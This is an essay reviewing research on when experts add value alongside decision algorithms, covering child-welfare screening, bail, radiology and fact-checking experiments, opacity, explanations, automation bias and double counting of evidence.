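The most encouraging evidence for experts comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline screeners decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that rates each report from 1 to 20, using public records to predict events such as a child's removal from home. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a report if the predicted risk of removal was 18 or higher. The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had displayed scores that were too low or too high, most of them only slightly.

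In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and found that screeners followed the tool less often when it was wrong. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the others. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. There they investigated 66% of all reports that needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss, but 57% of those that needed it only because of the fault.

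Despite that second difference, the mistaken warnings may still have done harm. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a follow-up with the same short title, compared reports with similar correct scores. Screeners seemed more likely to investigate when a warning appeared by mistake, and those investigations seemed less likely to end in help for the family. This would be automation bias, giving the algorithm's output more weight than it deserves. But there were only 41 such reports, too few to be sure.

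The evidence about outcomes is limited. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether to offer the family services. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose scores were too low led to an offer of services, compared with 15% of the rest. This suggests that the screeners were right to worry. However, the offer reflects another professional's judgement and doesn't measure harm to the child. The selective labels problem also applies, because nobody knows what investigators would have found in the reports that screeners dismissed. And the fault didn't affect families at random, so the affected families may have differed from the others in ways that made the danger easier to notice.

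The study also does not show that screeners can beat a tool that works. De-Arteaga and colleagues mostly judged the screeners by how closely they followed the score the tool should have displayed. The screeners could hear the call, but they could also look up the correct records in the county's system, so some of what they knew was information the algorithm was supposed to have. The study is still a good argument against full automation, because software acting alone on the wrong zeros would have dismissed reports that the screeners caught. But that argument depends on experts having their own access to the facts and knowing how to use it, and many of these screeners had learned the job before the tool arrived.

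The screeners also narrowed a racial gap in investigations. With the tool's help, they investigated 62% of reports involving a Black child and 53% of other reports. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that if the tool had picked the same number of reports by itself, the figures would have been 66% and 51%. They had no outcomes for the dismissed reports, so they could not tell whether the screeners' decisions were also more accurate.

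### Choosing the expert as well as the case

Most deferral rules compare the algorithm with a typical expert, and the bail study shows how misleading that can be. Which expert decides a case matters as much as which cases go to experts. Suppose an algorithm is right in 80% of cases of a certain type, nine experts are right in 76%, and a tenth is right in 90%. The experts' average is 77.4%, so a rule based on that average would leave every such case with the algorithm. Sending the cases to the tenth expert instead would produce 10 more correct decisions per 100, while sending them to whoever is on duty would produce an average of 2.6 fewer.

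It is hard to identify the one expert in ten who beats the algorithm. The judges in the bail study had about 610 cases each and released roughly 500 defendants, around 16% of whom misbehaved. With numbers that small, luck alone could easily move a judge's misconduct rate by three percentage points in either direction, more than the average gap between the judges and the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues therefore estimated what share of judges beat the algorithm, but warned that their figures for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify which ones. A judge's age, politics and experience did not help identify them either. The one notable difference was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, and a court could hardly assign cases on that basis.

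It may be easier to identify good reasons for overriding the algorithm than to identify the judges who override it well. The 62 judges made about 6,800 overrides. If they had recorded the fact that prompted each one, the court could have pooled the cases and checked which facts predicted misconduct, then told the other judges about those facts or added them to the algorithm. But it could have checked the results directly only for defendants who were released.

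## Is an algorithm's opacity a reason to keep an expert?

Judges who override a risk score well seem to have information about the defendant that the algorithm lacks. Another common argument for keeping experts is that algorithms can be opaque, meaning that the people who use them, or are assessed by them, cannot follow how they get from input to output. Some algorithms, like the neural networks used to read scans, may be too complicated for anyone to understand. Companies keep others secret, such as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions.

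One argument for keeping an expert is that the institution should have someone who can judge the case independently, because users cannot follow how an opaque algorithm reached its answer and so cannot see from its reasoning when it has failed. A separate argument is that an institution that jails people or refuses them benefits owes them reasons they can contest, which an opaque algorithm doesn't supply.

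### Replacing the opaque algorithm

One response is to remove the opacity. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) proposes that institutions should not use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. People can follow an interpretable model, often because it is very simple. COMPAS uses more than 130 facts about a defendant, but a model with three rules was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The simpler model predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

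A simple model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If a clerk has a 1% chance of getting each entry wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

Interpretable models also make it easier for experts to use facts about a case that the algorithm was not given. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who thinks the score includes the crime's seriousness may give that seriousness too little weight. If a judge raises the risk estimate because of a fact that the score already includes, that fact counts twice.

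Rudin's proposal is most convincing for records with meaningful entries, such as age and number of arrests, where simple and complex models tend to be about equally accurate. Complex models are much better at reading images, although developers can make some of them partly interpretable without losing accuracy. A hospital may therefore have to choose between an accurate opaque algorithm and a less accurate one that its doctors can follow. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* defends interpretability partly on the ground that clinicians may prefer an interpretable model even if it is less accurate. Their preference matters if they would otherwise ignore the algorithm, but patients whose disease the simpler model misses may not share it.

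### Trusting an algorithm because it works

Others think demonstrated accuracy matters more than explanation, particularly in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was wrong. On this view, a hospital should test an algorithm carefully, use it only for the task on which it was tested, and prefer it to any less accurate alternative. Some who hold this view call a general preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".

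In a well-known case, researchers predicting deaths from pneumonia found that their model gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. This was because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go home would have put these patients in danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and change the weight given to asthma. Defenders of accuracy can rightly reply that the prediction was correct for patients receiving the usual care, and that the danger came from using it for an untested purpose. But people can more easily notice such a mismatch before anyone is harmed if they can inspect the model.

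Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that doctors are justified in believing a result, even if they cannot trace how the algorithm reached it, if the process that produced it is reliable. Evidence of reliability includes tests against known answers, checks that the results don't depend on quirks of the model, the system's record in use, and expert judgement.

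Durán and Jongsma still want to keep humans involved, because a doctor can trust a prediction without knowing what to do about it. Suppose an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor might give antibiotics immediately, while another might wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. This is a good reason for doctors to discuss treatment with the family, but it has little to do with opacity, since they would face the same choice if the prediction were fully transparent. The reason is also weaker in eye screening, where a programme can decide in advance how many needless referrals it will accept to catch one more case of disease.

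Reliability testing weakens the second step of the argument from opacity. Users don't have to understand an algorithm's reasoning to know when it is likely to fail, because they can predict its errors from past cases, as Raghu and colleagues did with retinal photographs. But these predictions are much less dependable for new kinds of case. Rudin describes a neural network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images. The word referred to the type of X-ray machine, which hospitals often take to patients who are too ill to move, so it could help the network predict disease without detecting it. Testers who used more images from the same hospitals would mistake this shortcut for an ability to detect disease. At a hospital that labelled its images differently, the network's accuracy could fall while its reported confidence stayed high.

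People can sometimes catch such a failure without understanding it. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google displayed air-quality estimates from the company BreezoMeter. BreezoMeter's model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities when other models showed it was dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. People could not see why the model was wrong, but they had other evidence about the air.

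### What the expert can check

An expert who receives only a score has little to go on when checking it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that if an institution uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for a task, the person supervising it has no good way to tell which of its answers to accept. People also struggle to watch for rare faults for more than about half an hour, and they become less watchful as a system proves more reliable.

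Some human factors specialists have therefore concluded, rather reluctantly, that people should stay out of the parts of a decision that a system reliably handles better than they do. They can then take full responsibility for the rest. In 2018, New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which receives about two million injury claims a year, planned a system like this. The software would accept simple claims, such as one for stitching a cut, and send incomplete or complicated ones to staff. Only staff could decline a claim.

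This advice is compatible with the argument from opacity if the expert's job is to judge cases independently rather than to supervise the algorithm. Staff can leave simple, familiar claims to software that has proved reliable on them, but they should not assume it will be equally reliable on a new kind of injury.

Another objection is that experts are partly opaque too. A radiologist may recognise a tumour without being able to say how, and the reasons people give after a decision are sometimes rationalisations. Durán and Jongsma add that doctors already take responsibility for results from MRI scanners they don't fully understand. If opacity alone disqualified a decision-maker, it would disqualify many good doctors. But radiologists who can't explain how they read a scan may still catch the software's errors, as long as they and the software tend to make mistakes on different cases.

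### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Developers often try to make an opaque algorithm easier to check by adding a separate explanation, such as a map of the parts of an image that most affected its answer. Rudin objects that these explanations can be inaccurate. For example, because criminal records and age are correlated with race in US data, an explanation based on race might closely match the predictions of a model that never uses race. It would then be false to tell defendants that the model rated them as risky because they are Black. The maps can also be uninformative. In one of Rudin's examples, the map for why a picture might show a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map for why it might show a flute.

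*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can help clinicians understand how a system behaves, justify their decisions and make fewer mistakes. Experiments can test whether explanations reduce mistakes, but a rise in overall accuracy does not by itself show that people are catching the algorithm's errors, because if an algorithm is usually right, anything that persuades people to follow it more often may raise their accuracy.

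Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, separated the two effects. They asked 240 people, none of them professional car buyers, to judge the prices of used cars with help from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw written explanations. Some also saw the system's separate assessments of the photographs and the technical details, which it had combined into its advice.

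| What participants saw | Accepted the advice when it was right | Overrode it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Combined advice only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate assessments as well | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations raised overall accuracy from about 62% to 65%, but only because people accepted more correct advice. They did not catch more errors. Following the system every time would have given 75% accuracy. The separate assessments made people significantly worse at catching errors. This effect came from cases where the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Participants received no feedback, so they could not learn this.

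Explanations have had mixed results in medicine as well. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* reviewed 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations helped in five studies, made no difference in six and did harm in two. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a study of 76 dermatologists. Their average accuracy was 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added, but 20 of them did worse with the explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. It reached 88.5% when maps explaining the predictions were added, but this further gain could be due to chance.

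Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable recent result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, while others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three formats. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, were not clearly more accurate than those working alone.

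Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists recognise the model's mistakes, but their detailed figures only weakly support this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed 30.4% of wrong diagnoses. Those who saw a bare diagnosis followed 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the brief text that came with it was correct. The model was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, at 80% compared with 75%. The advantage of showing radiologists the reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for whether the model's answers were correct. But it was not significant when the researchers compared only cases on which the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. The evidence against showing a list of five diagnoses is clearer, because radiologists who saw one followed the model's top diagnosis at least 63% of the time when it was wrong.

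Explanations may fail to reveal errors because they describe the system's reasoning without adding evidence about the case. In the car experiment, a fluent account of why a price was fair gave participants no new information about the car. Mishra and colleagues cite research by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which seeing how a model reached its prediction could make people less likely to notice large errors, apparently because they focused on the model instead of the case. This is also a problem for Rudin's proposal. An interpretable model helps developers and auditors find faults, but a busy judge may not use it to catch an error about the defendant. An explanation seems more useful if it directs experts to something they can verify, such as a spot on a scan.

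### Reasons for the people affected

The people affected by a decision might need explanations even if experts never benefited from them. In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced a complex, proprietary model to evaluate its teachers and used the results to help decide whom to dismiss. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) argues that such secrecy prevents "informed self-advocacy", meaning people's ability to influence the rules that govern them, plan their lives around those rules, and challenge mistakes. The argument applies to institutions that people can't realistically avoid, whether a person or a computer makes the decisions.

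The right that Vredenburgh defends would require institutions to explain their general rules and the reasons for them, tell people what usually leads to a better outcome, and provide free experts to help them understand and respond. It wouldn't require an account of how the algorithm processed each case.

Knowing an algorithm's general rules can be enough to spot a mistake in an individual case. The Australian government checked whether people had been overpaid benefits by using an algorithm that spread their yearly income evenly over the year. If someone earned 26,000 dollars in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six, the algorithm would treat them as earning about 1,000 dollars a fortnight while claiming, when they had earned nothing. Once campaigners publicised the method, people with irregular work could see why their debt notices were wrong and challenge them.

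Complex algorithms are harder to reconcile with the right to explanation. Vredenburgh would let an institution keep a complex algorithm and explain its decisions through a simpler set of rules that approximates it. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 applicants, and the simpler rules would have refused only 900 of them. The other 100 would receive a reason that doesn't apply to them. The agency could avoid this by following the simpler rules whenever the two conflict, but then it might as well use those rules from the start. Vredenburgh accepts that approximation has limits. When a high-stakes decision imposes a harm or concerns something people are entitled to, the right rules out procedures so opaque that people can't learn how to comply with the rules. For high-stakes benefits such as jobs, more general explanations may be acceptable, as long as no applicants have a much better understanding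 than others.

Some philosophers doubt that there is a general right to explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that such a right is often unnecessary, impractical or badly targeted. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. This objection applies less to Vredenburgh's version, which mainly requires institutions to justify their rules. An applicant also can't learn from good overall outcomes whether the agency has their income wrong. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues for openness on political grounds, because the public must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs it.

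The right to reasons requires someone who can explain a decision and get a mistake corrected, whatever rights to human intervention the law provides. An expert doesn't have to approve every decision to meet this requirement. When Indiana automated its welfare system, applicants received notices refusing them benefits for "failure to cooperate". Previously, they could have called a caseworker and learned that they had forgotten to sign a form. A caseworker who had approved each notice without knowing about the missing signature would not have helped them.

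### Where opacity calls for an expert

In a review of the debate over medical AI, Blackman finds a compelling case against opaque algorithms that act on their own, but not against all opaque medical algorithms. Even the case against autonomous ones depends on what they decide. An opaque program that can only accept injury claims is easier to justify than one that can also refuse them, because nobody has to contest an acceptance. For refusals and other harmful decisions, an institution should use rules it can state, or have a person examine the evidence and give reasons for the result.

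Opacity is also a reason to have experts judge some cases without first seeing the algorithm's answer. Suppose a hospital's software reads 10,000 scans a month and radiologists independently read a random 200 of them. If they normally disagree with the software on 5% of scans, the hospital can expect about 10 disagreements. If a change in the patients or equipment raises the rate to 15%, it can expect about 30, which is enough to prompt an investigation even if nobody understands how the software works. Asking radiologists to approve all 10,000 answers would take far more of their time, and could hide the change if they tended to agree with the software. But the sample would reveal a problem too late for some patients, so a hospital that is about to replace its scanners should have radiologists read all the new images until it has tested the software on them.

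## Why does showing experts the algorithm's answer often fail to help?

Most of the diagnostic software that US regulators have approved is for assisted decisions, in which a doctor sees the software's answer but still decides the case. When researchers compare experts' decisions with and without an algorithm's output, they find that the output often doesn't improve them, and in some kinds of case makes them worse. The arrangement looks safe because an expert who weighs evidence correctly can't do worse on average with more of it.

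### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues designed their experiment to find out why seeing an algorithm's answer often fails to help experts. Their chest X-ray algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists they tested. They recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and gave them X-rays from a pool of 324 past Stanford patients. The radiologists were about as accurate as the Stanford staff who made the original diagnoses, so they seem to have taken the task seriously.

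Every radiologist saw the X-ray, and the researchers varied whether they also saw the algorithm's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The predictions were probabilities, such as a 30% chance of an airspace opacity, a patch of lung that looks white because something other than air fills it. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The algorithm had learned from 224,316 X-rays but never saw a history, so the history was contextual information, meaning facts about a case that the expert has and the algorithm was not given. Such facts can clarify an ambiguous image. An opacity is often pus from pneumonia, but if the patient has no cough, it is more likely to be blood, and cancer becomes a more likely cause.

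Radiologists differ greatly in skill, so the researchers compared each one's readings across the conditions. The largest group read different patients' cases in each condition. A second group read the same 60 patients' cases four times, with at least two weeks between readings to let them forget the cases. A third read 50 patients' cases without the predictions and then again with them.

Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so five chest specialists at Mount Sinai set the reference standard. Each studied the X-ray and the patient's history and estimated the probability of every finding. A finding counted as present if the average estimate was above 50%. The main results held under several changes to the standard, including lowering the cut-off to 30% and removing cases on which the specialists were almost evenly divided. But the standard was harder for the algorithm to match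 because the specialists had read the histories.

The main measure was deviation, the gap between a radiologist's stated probability and the standard. A radiologist who gives a finding a 30% probability has a deviation of 0.70 if the finding is present and 0.30 if it is absent. The average deviation across the experiment was 0.22.

For a randomly chosen pair of patients, one with a finding and one without, the algorithm gives the patient with the finding a higher probability of having it 85% of the time. A formula that combined the algorithm's prediction with a radiologist's unaided answer raised this to 88%, so the radiologists' answers contained useful information that the algorithm's prediction lacked.

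When radiologists saw the algorithm's predictions, the average distance between their probabilities and the algorithm's shrank by 18%, but their deviation from the standard did not fall significantly. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced that deviation by 4%. The gain is small, less than 0.01 on an average deviation of 0.22, but it shows that the radiologists could use facts the algorithm lacked. Readings also took about 4% longer with the predictions.

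Not knowing how good the algorithm is probably doesn't explain the failure. Before they started, the radiologists read about how it had performed compared with other doctors, saw its output on 50 example patients and passed a comprehension test. Afterwards, only 16% said they thought it was inaccurate. Offering some radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

### Gains and losses that cancel out

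The average effect is near zero because it combines large effects in both directions. When the algorithm gave a finding a probability below 20%, radiologists who saw the prediction came closer to the standard. When the probability was in the middle of the scale, they did worse with the prediction than without it and made more wrong decisions about treatment. Predictions also helped radiologists who were initially unsure, but harmed those who were initially confident that a finding was absent.

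Because of this pattern, a hospital that combines triage with assistance may do harm by showing radiologists the uncertain predictions that led the algorithm to defer cases to them. Those are the cases where the hospital most needs an independent opinion.

Giving the algorithm too little weight could not produce such harm by itself. Suppose the evidence justifies moving from 50% to 80%, and a sceptical radiologist moves only to 60%. Most of the benefit is lost, but 60% is still better than 50%. The researchers therefore looked for a second mistake, using a formula for how people combine evidence:

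log(stated odds) = *b* × log(strength of the algorithm's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

The odds of a finding are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. The strength of a piece of evidence is the factor by which it should multiply the odds. Someone who weighs everything correctly has *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and measures the strength of the algorithm's evidence after allowing for what they already knew.

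The radiologists gave the algorithm's output less weight than it deserved, which is called automation neglect. Their estimated weights were 0.26 on the algorithm's evidence and 0.88 on their own. At a weight of 0.26, evidence that should quadruple the odds multiplies them by only 1.4.

The second mistake was counting the same evidence twice. The algorithm and the radiologist look at the same X-ray, so the algorithm's answer partly reflects evidence the radiologist has already used. Agarwal and colleagues compared three versions of the formula, and the version that best fitted the answers was the one in which radiologists treat the algorithm's evidence as entirely separate from their own.

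Experts can count the same evidence twice when they see an algorithm's answer. Suppose one in five patients has a certain finding, which is odds of 1 to 4. A radiologist notices a shadow that is four times as common in patients with the finding as in patients without it. Multiplying the odds by four gives 1 to 1, or 50%. The algorithm also reports 50%, based on the same shadow and nothing else. Its report adds no new information, so the radiologist should stay at 50%. A radiologist who mistakes the report for separate evidence multiplies by four again and gets odds of 4 to 1, or 80%.

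Double counting can push the radiologist the wrong way. Suppose the algorithm's estimate is 30%, based on the shadow and some reassuring details that the radiologist missed. This estimate already accounts for everything the radiologist saw, so the radiologist should lower their own estimate to 30%. But 30% is higher than the 20% risk for patients in general, so a radiologist who forgets the overlap will take it as a further sign of disease.

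| Algorithm's report | Correct conclusion | Double counting with full weight on the algorithm | Double counting with a weight of 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, from the shadow alone | 50% | 80% | 59% |
| 30%, from the shadow and reassuring details | 30% | 63% | 53% |

(The radiologist's own odds are even in this example, so the weight of 0.88 on them changes nothing.)

The radiologists in the experiment behaved much like this. When the algorithm gave a probability between 20% and 60%, those who saw it raised their own probabilities on average, when they should on average have lowered them. The researchers also sorted the assessments by how double counting would affect each one, and measured how the algorithm's predictions had changed the deviation.

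| Effect of treating the evidence as separate | Share of assessments | Observed change in deviation | Estimated change with correct use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, perhaps too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Multiplying each observed change by its group's share and adding the results gives about +0.002, so the gains in the first group almost exactly cancel the losses in the other two. Using the same predictions correctly would have reduced the deviation in all three groups.

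This explanation is less secure than the main results. The researchers did not register this part of the analysis in advance, and it assumes that a radiologist's stated probabilities reflect all the information that both the radiologist and the algorithm drew from the image. The weights are also averages across radiologists who varied widely. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the algorithm's predictions, and neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones would.

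### The best division of the X-rays

Agarwal and colleagues then used the algorithm's prediction for each case to work out who should decide it: the algorithm alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. They priced a reading at $10, roughly what they had paid, and inferred from the radiologists' recommendations that a false alarm was half as bad as a missed finding.

For airspace opacity, the algorithm should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than about $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51%, and in most of these they should not see the algorithm's prediction. The division with the least harmful errors would also save about $4.90 of reading time per patient compared with having an unaided radiologist read every case.

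Assistance has such a small role because the predictions helped radiologists when the algorithm was confident that a finding was absent, and the algorithm alone did even better on those cases. When the algorithm was unsure, radiologists did better than it did, but seeing its predictions made them worse. If radiologists had used the evidence correctly, the share of assisted cases in the best division would rise sharply once a missed finding cost more than $100, and the algorithm would decide only 21% of cases alone when the cost reached $10,000.

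Two simplifications make this division hard to copy directly. First, it treats each finding separately, while a radiologist reports on the whole image, and the algorithm might be sure about a patient's lungs but unsure about the heart. Second, the radiologists didn't know that a system might be choosing cases for them. A doctor who receives only the cases an algorithm found difficult can work out that they are difficult, and may read them differently.

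### Checking facts with GPT-4o

An experiment on fact-checking allowed for this second problem. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) first measured how accurate people are at each probability an AI system might show them. They used the results to predict which division would work best, then tested the predictions on new participants. The figures here come from the August 2026 version.

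In the first stage, 1,501 US adults each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time. GPT-4o had no internet access, but the participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and learned after each statement whether they had been right.

People were right 73.5% of the time, and GPT-4o alone was right 73.3% of the time. The two figures are close only because people did worse than GPT-4o in some cases and better in others. When GPT-4o gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to copy it. When it gave 50%, copying it would have been no better than chance, but people were right about 62% of the time.

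About 2,000 new participants then worked under five arrangements. The table also includes full automation for comparison. Human time is averaged over all statements, including those that nobody had to read.

| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without GPT-4o's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, who see the probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People, who see one of only three possible probabilities | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
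| GPT-4o alone | 73.3% | none |
| GPT-4o when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| GPT-4o when confident, otherwise people who see it | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

If people must decide everything, showing them GPT-4o's probability is worthwhile, since it raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points, but they still did worse than GPT-4o alone. Once GPT-4o decided the statements it was confident about, showing people its probability on the others added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Combining the answers more cleverly would not have helped much, since the best formula the researchers could find for merging people's assisted answers with GPT-4o's probabilities reached 75.3%.

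The fact-checkers failed for a different reason from the radiologists. They were far too sure of themselves, and 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Double counting was a minor problem because their evidence often came from web searches and overlapped little with GPT-4o's. When Agarwal and colleagues fitted a similar formula to the fact-checkers' answers, the weights were 0.8 on the AI's evidence and 1.6 on the fact-checkers' own. Correcting the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the neglect of GPT-4o would have raised it by only 0.1. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. Two experiments on such different tasks can't establish that, but they do show that similarly disappointing average results can have different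 causes.

Assistance may look worse as AI improves. The researchers recalculated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, assuming people would respond to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. With web search, Sol alone judged 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly. If people saw its probabilities and made every decision, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division would still leave people 13.9% of the statements, but would beat full automation by only 0.4 points. Sol's true accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

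### Better than the expert, or better than both?

Whether assistance fails depends on what it is compared with. The assisted fact-checkers did better than the unassisted ones but worse than GPT-4o. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found the same thing on a much larger scale. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

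To compare tasks as different as diagnosis and writing, the researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual results vary. The combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or algorithms alone, whichever did better. Part of the second gap may be an artefact, because the higher of two imprecise measurements, used here as the benchmark, tends to be a little too high by chance.

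Whether combining people with an AI helps depends heavily on which is better alone. When people were better, the combination beat them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and others, who used the same design for several tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 69%. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

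If so, assistance works worst where the algorithm has overtaken the experts, and best where they still outperform it and an institution has the least reason to consider automation. The bowel-lesion study that Campagner and colleagues analysed fits this pattern, since the doctors were better than the AI to begin with and assistance helped.

The type of task also mattered. Combinations of people and AI showed performance losses on tasks in which people chose between fixed options, as in most high-stakes decisions, and seemed to show gains when people created something, such as a text or an image. Displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference, and neither did the type of participant.

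In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested what happens when people can correct an algorithm. They asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to use short profiles of US high-school pupils to predict how each had ranked, from 1 to 100, in a mathematics test. Participants chose between advice from a statistical model and advice from another person, which the researchers had selected to be nearly identical to the model's. Some had to submit the advice unchanged, while others could adjust it.

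People who could adjust the advice did so 63% of the time, and their predictions were slightly less accurate than those of people who could not, with an average error of 18.0 places compared with 17.4. They adjusted the worst advice less often, changing 60% of recommendations that were at least 26 places out and 64% of the others. When they did adjust the worst recommendations, they also made smaller changes.

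The participants had no way to do better, because they had the same profile as the model and no feedback. The largest errors probably concerned pupils whose profiles gave no hint of their results, so the advice would have looked reasonable to anyone who had only the profile. The experiment is therefore good evidence against adding a reviewer who knows no more than the model, but weak evidence about a doctor who has examined the patient. People also chose the algorithm over the human adviser more often when they could change its advice (73% of the time, compared with 66% when they could not). Letting staff change the advice might therefore be worth a small loss of accuracy if they would otherwise refuse to use a good algorithm.

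Evidence on doctors who use language models is also mixed. In *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, the physician Eric Topol says that several recent studies of generative AI had not shown the synergy with doctors that many had expected, though he adds that it is too early for a definitive verdict. The trial by Spitzer and colleagues is more encouraging, since radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning did better than those who worked alone, although outperforming unaided radiologists is the easier of the two comparisons.

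### Training and feedback

If experts misuse algorithms because they never learned to use them, practice with feedback should help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reexamines the studies in the Vaccaro analysis and finds that few gave people a chance to learn. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

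Results were somewhat better in those conditions. Combinations did 0.12 standard deviations better than the better of the two parties alone with feedback and 0.17 worse without it, though either figure could be consistent with no difference. When the AI also explained its answers, the gap was wider, with combinations 0.30 ahead with feedback and 0.31 behind without it. That would fit the disappointing results of explanations in experiments like the one on car prices, where participants never learned whether the advice had been right. Explanations may help only people who have had a chance to learn when such explanations accompany wrong answers.

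Berger and colleagues call this a correlation, because none of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. The result for explanations with feedback also rests on 24 measurements. Feedback may help less than expected, since participants in the fact-checking experiment saw the correct answer after every statement and still trusted themselves too much. Learning is harder in medicine, where a radiologist may wait months to find out whether a shadow was cancer, and for many patients never finds out.

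Training would also have to correct both of the radiologists' mistakes together. In the odds example, teaching radiologists to give the algorithm full weight without also teaching them to allow for shared evidence would move their answer from 59% to 80%, when the correct answer is 50%. Telling them about the overlap is unlikely to be enough, because the radiologists in the experiment already knew that the algorithm used only the X-ray. More encouragingly, work by Martin that Agarwal and colleagues cite found that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from assistance. Hospitals could at least give doctors regular figures on how often they are right.

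### Asking for the expert's view first

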